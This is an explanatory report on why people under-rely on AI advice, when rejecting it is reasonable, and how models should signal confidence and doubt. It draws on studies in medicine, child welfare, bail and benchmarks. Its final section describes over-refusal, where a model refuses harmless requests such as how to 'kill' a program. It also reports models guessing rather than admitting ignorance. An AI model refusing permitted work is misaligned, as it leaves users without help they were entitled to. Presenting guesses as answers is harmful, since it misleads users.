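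Ignorance of the AI's record does not seem to explain this. The researchers told half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and did better than most humans, but these participants revised their estimates in much the same way as the others. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, the informed group answered 68% on average and the other group 67%. Both groups slightly underrated the AI, but their estimates of its accuracy were still higher than their own accuracy.

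People's confidence in themselves predicted their behaviour about as well as their opinion of the AI did. Kovach and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave the AI when it contradicted them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.34. People who believed the AI was ten points more accurate gave it 0.034 more weight on average, and people who were ten points more confident in their own first estimates gave it 0.028 less. These are correlations, and people took the survey after the task, so they may partly have been explaining what they had just done.

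This reluctance may have little to do with AI. Kovach and colleagues also examined data from a 2022 experiment by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people revised their estimates similarly whether identical advice was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. Judging faces for a possible $6 bonus is also very different from professional work, though the radiologists in the previous section gave AI predictions too little weight as well.

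### Reasons other than accuracy

Some people would refuse a system even if they knew how accurate it was, because they care about how a bad outcome comes about. Betrayal aversion is the tendency to mind a harm more when it comes from the person or device that was supposed to prevent it. In a 2003 study, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two airbags. A driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying with the first airbag, and a 1% chance with the second, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the force of the airbag itself. Most people preferred the less safe option in choices like this. When the researchers replaced the extra risk with an equal one that involved no betrayal, most people chose the safer device.

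The same feeling could turn people against a driverless car that prevents many crashes but occasionally causes one that a human driver would have avoided. But the experiment does not show how much betrayal aversion reduces AI use, because airbags do not make decisions and people chose between descriptions rather than products they would use.

People may also want to keep control for its own sake. Dzindolet and colleagues asked students why they had staked their reward on their own answers rather than the aid's. Among students whose aid had made about as many mistakes as they had, 71% replied that switching would not earn them more. But staying would not earn them more either, so this doesn't explain why they preferred their own answers. The researchers suggest that relying on oneself provides a feeling of control, though they did not test this. If they are right, some people who would reject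 a system that makes the whole decision for them will accept one that lets them adjust its output.

Other students felt they should rely on themselves. One wrote that it seemed "more 'fair'" for the reward to depend on their own performance. About 17% of students with an automated aid gave reasons of this kind, compared with 44% of those whose helper was another person, so this sense of obligation is a poor explanation for why people would resist AI in particular.

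Relying on a machine can threaten professionals' idea of what their job is. In an early example, Zuboff's credit analysts felt that a computer was intruding on their "brain" work. Dietvorst and colleagues found a hint of the same reaction among students with no career at stake, who were more willing to bet on the model over someone else's predictions than over their own. The researchers suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace. Overconfidence in one's own predictions could produce the same result, and few studies separate the two explanations.

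A professional may also have reason to worry about being judged for using a system. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Victoria Shaffer and colleagues, in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a human. A doctor who hides or avoids a diagnostic tool for this reason may fully understand how accurate it is. Fear of legal blame can have a similar effect (see "What can track records, certification and liability rules add?").

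Patients may accept that a system is accurate on average but doubt that it will be accurate for them. In 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge published experiments on what they call uniqueness neglect, people's worry that a machine will overlook what is special about their case. In one experiment, they offered students a free stress assessment. The students read that the doctor and the computer had been equally accurate in the past, but about 40% signed up when a doctor would do the assessment and only about 26% when a computer would. In other experiments, people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI care more, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised.

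The business school experiments fit this explanation. People rated themselves better than the model at treating each student as an individual. When they ranked states by number of airline passengers, they did not rate themselves better at treating each state individually, and in the larger version of the study they rated the model better.

People who believe their case is too unusual for an AI system are sometimes right. A system trained mostly on data from adults may do badly with a child, and a patient with a rare combination of illnesses has good reason to ask how many similar patients were in the training data. Rejecting the system for this reason is under-reliance when the person can't name a relevant difference, or when a human expert would be just as unfamiliar with the case.

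### Distrust of the companies behind AI

A person may accept that a system is competent and still doubt that it serves their interests. Dzindolet and colleagues describe how Bonnie Muir, in early research on trust in machines, drew on theories of trust between people and treated technical competence and fiduciary responsibility as separate grounds for trust. Fiduciary responsibility is the duty to put another person's interests before one's own.

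A bank's AI adviser may predict returns very accurately and still recommend the bank's own funds when a competitor's are cheaper. Evidence that its predictions have improved would not reassure a customer who suspects this favoritism. It might even make the customer more suspicious, since a system that models markets and customers more accurately could also be better at steering customers.

In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 70% of American adults who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly in their products. In Pew's 2026 survey, described earlier, people who didn't use chatbots were more likely to cite concern about their personal information than doubts about accuracy as a major reason. Worrying about personal information is not quite the same as distrusting a company, because a company can lose data through carelessness or theft. But a more accurate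 chatbot would not resolve either concern.

It is less clear how much this distrust reduces use. Americans' use of AI has grown while their trust in it has hardly changed, so many people evidently use products from companies they have doubts about. A good test would offer people the same system under different company names and record who uses it. People who refuse to give a company their medical history may also be acting reasonably, even if the company's AI would have given good advice.

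### The kind of remedy each cause calls for

A remedy can fail because it addresses the wrong cause. Telling people the AI's accuracy made little difference in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, since most already had a fairly good idea of it. The same information might help someone who has seen an AI system's mistakes but never counted their own, though it would not help a customer who thinks the system is designed to put the bank's interests first.

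| Cause | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|
| Visible errors | A fair comparison between the system's errors and the user's |
| False alarms | Changes to the alerts rather than to the staff |
| Overrated skill | Feedback on the user's own accuracy |
| Holding on to a first judgement | Changes to how and when advice enters the decision |
| Fear of betrayal | Assurance about rare, serious harms, and someone who answers for them |
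| Loss of control or professional identity | A different division of the work |
| Belief that one's own case is unique | Evidence about how the system does on similar cases |
| Distrust of the company | Outside checks and duties that someone can enforce |

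## When is it reasonable not to rely on an AI system?

Users can reasonably reject an AI system's advice when following it would probably do more harm than ignoring it. This can be true even if the system is more accurate than the user, because some mistakes are much worse than others. A user may also have relevant information that the system lacks, or object to a machine making the decision. But people can use these same reasons as excuses, so this section also covers how to distinguish valid reasons from excuses.

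### How likely the advice has to be right

Suppose a user and an AI system disagree on a yes-or-no question, and the AI's answer has a probability p of being right. Let C_o be the cost of following it when it is wrong, and C_u the cost of rejecting it when it is right. The expected cost of following is (1 − p) × C_o, and the expected cost of rejecting is p × C_u. Following is better when its expected cost is lower, which means:

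p > C_o / (C_o + C_u)

In the 100-scan example, the AI is right in 20 of the 25 disagreements, so p is 0.8.

| Cost of wrongly following, compared with wrongly rejecting | Threshold | Best choice when p is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 | Follow |
| Four times as high | 0.8 | Either |
| Nine times as high | 0.9 | Reject |

A doctor in the last row should keep their own answer, although the AI is the more accurate of the two.

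The formula uses the AI's accuracy in cases where it disagrees with the person, which can be far below its overall accuracy. For the specialist described earlier, a tool that is right on 70% of scans is right in only 11% of disagreements, so following it when they disagree makes sense only if wrongly rejecting it is more than about eight times as harmful as wrongly following it.

Doctors have long used the same rule to decide on treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's values to the model. Anticoagulants, for example, prevent blood clots but can cause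 serious bleeding. A patient who minds the bleeding twice as much has a threshold twice as high in this model, so two patients with the same risks can reasonably respond differently to the same recommendation.

The threshold also depends on what the AI recommends. Suppose that missing a fracture is nine times as bad as treating a healthy bone. If the AI reports a fracture and the doctor sees none, the doctor should follow the AI whenever it is more than 10% likely to be right. If the AI sees no fracture and the doctor does, the doctor should follow the AI only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. An AI that is 80% likely to be right in both cases should therefore be followed when it reports a fracture but not when it reports none.

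### Is rejecting good advice the safer mistake?

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) argue that under-reliance generally does less harm than over-reliance among community health workers in rural India. They showed 61 workers mock chatbot answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether they would follow each one. The workers rejected about 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 60% of the incorrect ones.

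The researchers focus on workers who follow the chatbot's incorrect answers, because this may lead them to give a patient the wrong dose. They argue that a worker who rejects a correct answer still has her training, supervisors and peers to rely on, so at worst the chatbot hasn't helped.

Even if this is right, it only means that wrongly following the chatbot's advice (C_o) does more harm than wrongly rejecting it (C_u). That was enough to justify caution in the experiment, where the chatbot was wrong half the time. But if a chatbot is right in 95% of disagreements, rejecting its advice is better only when wrongly following it does more than 19 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it.

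The argument also overlooks that rejecting correct advice can lead to the same harm as following incorrect advice. Suppose a health worker has to decide whether to refer a pregnant woman who may have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The woman stays at home without treatment whether the worker rejects correct advice to refer her or follows incorrect advice not to. The argument is strongest when a chatbot suggests something risky that the worker would not otherwise have done, such as giving an unfamiliar drug, and weakest when it points out something she has missed.

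The alternative to relying on the AI system may also be poor. Wadhwa and colleagues say these workers have limited training, little supervision and delayed access to expert advice. One worker said that her supervisor was often several kilometres away and that she rarely had a phone signal. Another stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, Kenya, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits an AI tool that checks clinicians' notes with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have sent the child home without the tool.

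The wider evidence on this tool, AI Consult, is less dramatic. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it, and Devex reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A later randomised trial covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The medical reference service epocrates reports that reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool. It also reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. So existing care was probably adequate for most patients over two weeks. The trial could easily miss a benefit to the rare child with a heart defect, especially if the harm would have taken months to appear.

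*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in child protection, covering 4,681 reported families in one American county. Teams of social workers decided which families to investigate, and for some families they could consult an algorithm's risk score. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated no more families overall. A team that refused to look at the score would have used the existing practice, which left more children injured.

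People with no expert to consult may still lose little by avoiding a chatbot if they can't get good answers from it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 members of the public considered ten medical scenarios. Those with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than people using their usual resources, although the AI models alone did so in 94.9%. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so today's chatbots may help more.

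Rejecting an AI system's correct advice can also be harmful when the fallback is good but slow. If a specialist would correct the mistake in three weeks, C_u includes the harm the patient suffers while waiting. There may be no such harm with a sprained ankle, but with a suspected stroke it could be most of the harm that prompt treatment would have prevented.

### When users know something the system doesn't

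In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sceptical child-welfare workers were often right to overrule an algorithm. The workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records such as a family's past contact with welfare services. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that the authorities would remove a child from home, it labelled the case "mandatory", and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

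The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some scores, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. If the workers had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not the score was correct.

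| Cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Investigated | Accepted for services after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score was too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Other cases | About 30% | 15% |

The workers investigated the underestimated cases about twice as often, and the investigators who visited were also much more likely to decide that these families needed help. The workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label.

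De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could still hear the caller and consult the original records, which often contained the correct information. The workers did not distrust the tool in general. After the county introduced it, they investigated more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones, and the share of investigated cases accepted for services rose from 18% to 21%.

The study is limited because the researchers judged most decisions against the corrected score, which is only a prediction, and could not see what services uninvestigated families would have needed. But researchers could hardly reproduce such a fault in a laboratory with real children at risk, and the visits provide some evidence that the workers had noticed real problems.

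The trial by Grimon and Mills also suggests that people can improve on a useful score. The algorithm had only past records, while the teams also knew what the caller had just reported. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to changes in a family's circumstances. The researchers estimate that the teams did better with the algorithm than the algorithm would have done alone, though the trial did not test the algorithm alone.

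### Good on average, poor for some people

A system can be very accurate on average and still be unreliable for a particular group. Imagine a tool that is right for 95% of patients without metal implants but only 65% of those with them. If one in ten patients has implants, its average accuracy is 92%. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time with both groups and makes errors unrelated to the tool's. When they disagree, the tool is right 83% of the time for patients without implants but only 32% of the time for those with them. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the doctor should follow the tool for patients without implants and overrule it for those with them.

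The doctor can do this only if someone has measured the tool's accuracy for each group, which is one purpose of an audit (see "What can track records, certification and liability rules add?").

People can also do worse than the system for the same group. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, social workers without the algorithm investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children. Those who had it investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores, and harm did not clearly increase. This finding is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. By contrast, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the Allegheny tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers did. Someone who rejects a system because it may be biased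 therefore needs to ask how biased the alternative is.

### Verification, privacy and skill

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person can reasonably reject an answer without having found anything wrong with it. Suppose a chatbot gives a lawyer a useful precedent an hour before a hearing, and the lawyer has no access to a legal database. Leaving out a real case may slightly weaken the argument, but the court may punish the lawyer for citing an invented one, as several courts have done. If citing an invented case would be 50 times as bad as leaving out a real one, the lawyer should use the citation only if it is more than 98% likely to be genuine.

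With a database, the lawyer can look it up. Checking is worthwhile when its burden is smaller than both the expected loss from following the advice and the expected loss from rejecting it. In the last row of the first table, the expected loss is 1.8 for following and 0.8 for rejecting, if wrongly rejecting counts as a loss of 1. A conclusive check is therefore worth a burden of up to 0.8. Being unable to check is a good reason to reject advice, but that reason isn't available to someone who could check in two minutes and doesn't bother.

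Privacy is different because the user gives it up before seeing any advice, however good the advice turns out to be. It is therefore a reason to avoid a system or withhold some information from it, but not to ignore the answer after typing in one's medical history. Other people may also lose privacy, since a question about a hereditary disease reveals something about the user's relatives. Irlenbusch cites a 2025 experiment in which people became less willing to sell their data when they learned that doing so would compromise other people's privacy.

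People may also avoid AI to keep their skills. The Allegheny workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which may be why they could tell when its scores looked wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after the tool was introduced will be able to do the same. If they can't, relying on the tool today will make it harder to notice its faults later.

If the doctor in the example otherwise always followed the AI, reading one scan in ten without it for practice would mean an average of 1.5 fewer right answers per 100 scans. The doctor could instead practise on old scans with known diagnoses, which would harm nobody and provide feedback. Concern for one's skills is therefore a better reason to practise regularly than to reject good advice about a current patient. It is a much better reason for a student to write an essay without a chatbot, because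 the purpose of the essay is to learn to write.

### Refusing on principle

Some people object to machines making certain decisions, however accurate the machines are. Hannon, Ciriello and Gal (2024), in *Just Because We Can, Doesn't Mean We Should*, criticise research on algorithm aversion for treating non-use mainly as bias or irrationality. They argue that non-use can be resistance based on people's values, and that this resistance may lead to systems that serve society better. For example, someone might believe that a defendant has a right to be judged by a person who can understand a plea for mercy and answer for the sentence, so evidence that an algorithm predicts reoffending more accurately wouldn't address their objection.

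It is harder to say whether people are mistaken when they avoid AI because they want to make their own decisions. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion. Irlenbusch describes an experiment in which people made too little use of both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. These people may have valued control over the decision more than the reward they lost. If so, they made no mistake, although researchers who measured only rewards would count their choice as one.

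Whether it is reasonable to refuse an AI system depends partly on who bears the risk. A patient who insists on a human diagnosis accepts a greater risk to their own health, and a competent adult is normally entitled to do that. A doctor who refuses on principle to use a diagnostic tool imposes the risk on patients who may not share the principle. The doctor could tell them and let them choose. An infant can't choose, so a child-protection worker who refuses on principle needs a justification that takes the child's injuries into account.

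A principled objection may also rule out fewer uses of AI than it first appears to. Someone who thinks only people should make a decision can still consult an AI system before making it.

### Telling a good reason from an excuse

People can give any of these reasons when they are simply reluctant to use AI. Workers may even have an incentive to claim knowledge they don't have. In the mathematical model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024), workers make forecasts using an algorithm and their own private information. Low-skill workers would forecast better by following the algorithm, but always following it would suggest they have nothing to add, so they sometimes overrule it to protect their reputations.

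The best evidence on whether people overrule a system for good reasons is how well their decisions turn out when they do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial, and often overruled it. The law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime.

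A judge might detain more people than the algorithm recommends only because the judge accepts less risk of crime, which is not a prediction error. To separate strictness from prediction errors, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge differs from the algorithm only in strictness, the same share of released defendants should miss court or reoffend. That share should be lower for a judge with useful extra information and higher for one who misreads defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, so the researchers estimated it using the nearly random assignment of cases to more and less lenient judges.

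Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% outperformed it. The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges overruled it well. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race.

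Human judgement did much worse in these results than in those from Allegheny County. The child-welfare workers there had an unusual advantage, because a fault made their tool wrong in ways their own records could reveal. Together, the studies suggest that employers should not assume private information is worth much without checking, but also that forbidding all overrides would waste the skill of people who use it well.

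Other reasons leave different traces in behaviour.

| Reason given | Evidence that supports it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm | The doctor rejects all-clears but accepts warnings | The doctor rejects both equally often |
| The system works badly for this group | The user follows it for other groups | The user rejects it for everyone |
| Nobody can check the advice | The user accepts similar advice after checking it | The user leaves easy checks undone |
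| The system threatens privacy | The user accepts a version that keeps the data private | The user refuses that version too |
| Machines should not decide | The objection does not depend on accuracy | The objection began after a visible mistake |

None of these tests is conclusive when applied to one person. For instance, thinking about a mistake may lead someone to discover a principle. The tests are more useful when an organisation records people's reasons before anyone knows who was right.

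This matters most for claims about how bad each kind of error is, because almost any record of overrides can look sensible if we decide that afterwards. Even the doctor's overrides in the 100-scan example, only a quarter of which were right, would be worthwhile if wrongly following the AI were more than three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. A hospital can find out how its doctors or patients weigh such errors by asking in advance how likely a disease would have to be before they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If a doctor gives a similar answer before seeing any results, the hospital can use it to judge whether the doctor's overrides made sense.

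## How should an AI model express confidence, doubt and refusal?

An AI model's caveats are useful when they appear mainly on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the user can't tell which. The table shows what the user learns from different ways of adding caveats.

| Answers with a caveat | Errors among them | Accuracy of the other answers |
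|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% |
| All 100 | 10 of 100 | There are no others |
| 20 chosen at random | About 2 of 20 | About 90% |
| 20 that include 8 of the errors | 8 of 20 | 97.5% |

If a model puts a caveat on every answer, the user can't tell which ones to check, and must either check all 100 or accept some unchecked. If it puts caveats on only 20, and 78 of the other 80 are right, the user can check the 20 and accept the rest. At five minutes per check, this saves more than six and a half hours compared with checking all 100, but lets two errors through.

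Even these caveats can cause under-reliance. A user who rejects all 20 doubtful answers instead of checking them loses 12 right answers to avoid eight wrong ones.

### How a model can estimate its own confidence

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, but calibration alone doesn't make its doubts useful. A model that gets 90 of 100 answers right would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 90% confidence in every answer, but the user wouldn't know which ones to check.

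The model also needs to give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Researchers often measure this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If we count ties as half, the 20 well-placed caveats score 0.83.

There are three common ways to get a confidence estimate out of a language model:

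- **Read the model's internal probabilities.** A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to "B" can serve as its confidence in B. For an open question, researchers can ask the model whether its own answer is true and read off the probability of "true".
- **Ask the same question several times.** If eight of ten answers name the same city, the estimate is 80%. This takes about ten times as much computing, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time will look certain.
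- **Ask the model to state its confidence** as a number or in words. This works with any chatbot, but nothing guarantees that the stated figure reflects the internal probabilities.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that large models' internal probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were in a suitable format.

A model's stated confidence is less reliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test. Most of them were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. A user who relied on stated confidence to decide which answers to check would check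 too few of the hard ones and too many of the easy ones.

One test varied the difficulty of the questions without changing their subject. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the age at which the person would die and how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They compared the stated chance with the true one from American life tables. Average stated confidence was 53.5% for the five models that reason at length before answering, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right. For the six simpler chat models, average confidence was 66.5% and the true chance was 52.8%. When the guess had to be within one year, however, average confidence across all the models was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

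### Training a model to admit doubt

Developers can make a model overconfident by how they reward it in training. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, and admitting ignorance still earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) on average, so the model does better to answer only when p is above 0.5.

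To train a model to state an accurate figure, a developer can use a penalty that depends on the stated confidence, c. The penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The average penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its chance of being right, p, so the model can't improve its average score by overstating or understating its confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT added a penalty of this kind to the usual reward for right answers. This substantially improved calibration without making the models less accurate.

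Even an accurate confidence estimate has to be put in a form users understand. Many people find probabilities hard to use, but words like "probably" mean different things to different readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a phrase as a spread of possible interpretations instead of a single number. The method estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using the model's past accuracy, looks up phrases that convey the corrected level, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. It reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions similar to those used to set it up. But other language models judged how confident the phrases sounded, so the method still needs testing on human readers.

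### What people infer from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model conveys its confidence to readers. In their experiments, 301 people read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They saw the model's explanations but not its internal probabilities. The table shows how well each source of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on the scale from 0.5 to 1.

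| Model | Its internal confidence | Readers' confidence in its usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but readers were only slightly better than chance at judging this. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

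The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were least confident in an answer that began "I am not sure", more confident in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the wording was "sure". So people respond sensibly to expressions of doubt, but they were also more confident in longer explanations, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

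Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the existing responses where the two happened to match. In these cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They did not test a working chatbot.

Knowing better when to doubt the model did not help participants answer more accurately, though. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps users who can look it up or ask someone, but users who can do neither may be better off following the model's answer anyway.

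### What "I'm not sure" does to reliance

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested expressions of doubt on 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Some had no AI help. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For some of these people, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubts did not indicate which answers were wrong.

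When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's agreement with it fell from 81% to 75% and their accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without AI help were right 74% of the time, so the expressions of doubt mostly helped people avoid being misled by an unreliable AI.

The cases where the AI was right matter most for under-reliance. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without doubt within each group. The table shows how often people reached the right answer.

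| Wording | AI right, no doubt | AI right, with doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Doubt made people in both groups lose some right answers, but it prevented more wrong ones because the AI was wrong so often. A more accurate AI could reverse that balance. If people responded at the same rates to an AI that was right 90% of the time and expressed first-person doubt about 100 randomly chosen answers, they would lose about 2.7 right answers by rejecting good advice and gain about 0.8 by resisting bad advice. With the impersonal wording, they would lose about 10.5 and gain about 1.5. At these response rates, first-person doubt helps only when fewer than about 74% of the answers that carry it are right, and impersonal doubt helps only when fewer than about 57%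 are.

These limits are rough, because the comparison was exploratory and used only eight questions. People might also respond differently to an AI they knew was usually right. But the calculation shows why wording that improves decisions with a poor system may worsen them with a good one. It also shows the value of expressing doubt where the AI is more likely to be wrong. In the opening example, 60% of the answers with a caveat are right, so first-person doubts in those answers would do slightly more good than harm.

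First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. On a five-point scale, their willingness was 3.25 when the system never expressed doubt, 3.36 with impersonal doubt and 2.91 with first-person doubt. One participant found the system too "non-committal" to trust. Kim and colleagues warn that this effect may be undesirable where people already trust an AI system too little.

### Does more detailed doubt help?

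A single caveat does not tell the user which part of a long answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) therefore tested more detailed displays in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They showed 192 people eight medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information, one saw a confidence score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step in the argument, and one saw doubtful words highlighted in red.

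| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays clearly improved accuracy. Highlighting individual words raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, whether the AI was right or wrong. People who saw the diagram of the argument opened fewer links and made fewer web searches than people who saw no scores, perhaps because the diagram made them feel they had already examined the answer.

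The scores themselves may have been the main problem. The researchers deliberately kept typical scores, which are often too high for wrong answers. The highlighting also showed how likely the model was to choose each word, which is a poor guide to truth. A model may split its probability between "doctor" and "physician" but give a high probability to a wrong dose. The study is good evidence that adding a confidence display to an ordinary model may not help, but it doesn't show what would happen if the display marked low confidence where the model was likely to be wrong.

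### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that guesses when it doesn't know makes all its answers harder to trust, because a guess can look just like an answer it has good grounds for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by an independent testing firm, measures how often this happens. Its hallucination rate is:

Wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

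A rate of 50% therefore means that a model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that half of its answers were wrong.

| Model | When tested in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

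In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the September figure is not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, developers have made some progress. GPT-6 Astra's rate was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 92%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for Google's best model in November 2025.

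The same test shows how guessing affects the reliability of the answers a user gets. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. When the models gave a definite answer, Fable 5.1 was wrong about one time in four and Carbon about one time in 14.

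A user can accept Carbon's answers on these subjects with fairly little checking, and look elsewhere when it declines to answer. With Fable 5.1, the user must either check every answer or accept many errors. Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers than Carbon per 100 questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It would be the better choice for someone who can easily spot a wrong answer, such as a programmer who runs the code, but not for someone who can't.

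These questions are meant to be hard, so the error rates are much higher than a user would see with everyday questions. The hallucination rate should always appear alongside accuracy, since a model that declined every question would be useless but score a perfect 0%.

Developers' figures may measure something else. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later changed the figure. A rate that counts errors among all answers to mostly easy questions can be far lower than one that counts only the questions a model failed, so anyone comparing models needs to know which rate is being reported.

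### Needless refusals and disclaimers

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request that it could have fulfilled. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer program because the question resembles one about violence. The user then goes without useful advice, just as if the model had given it and they had rejected it. They may reasonably conclude that the system isn't worth using next time.

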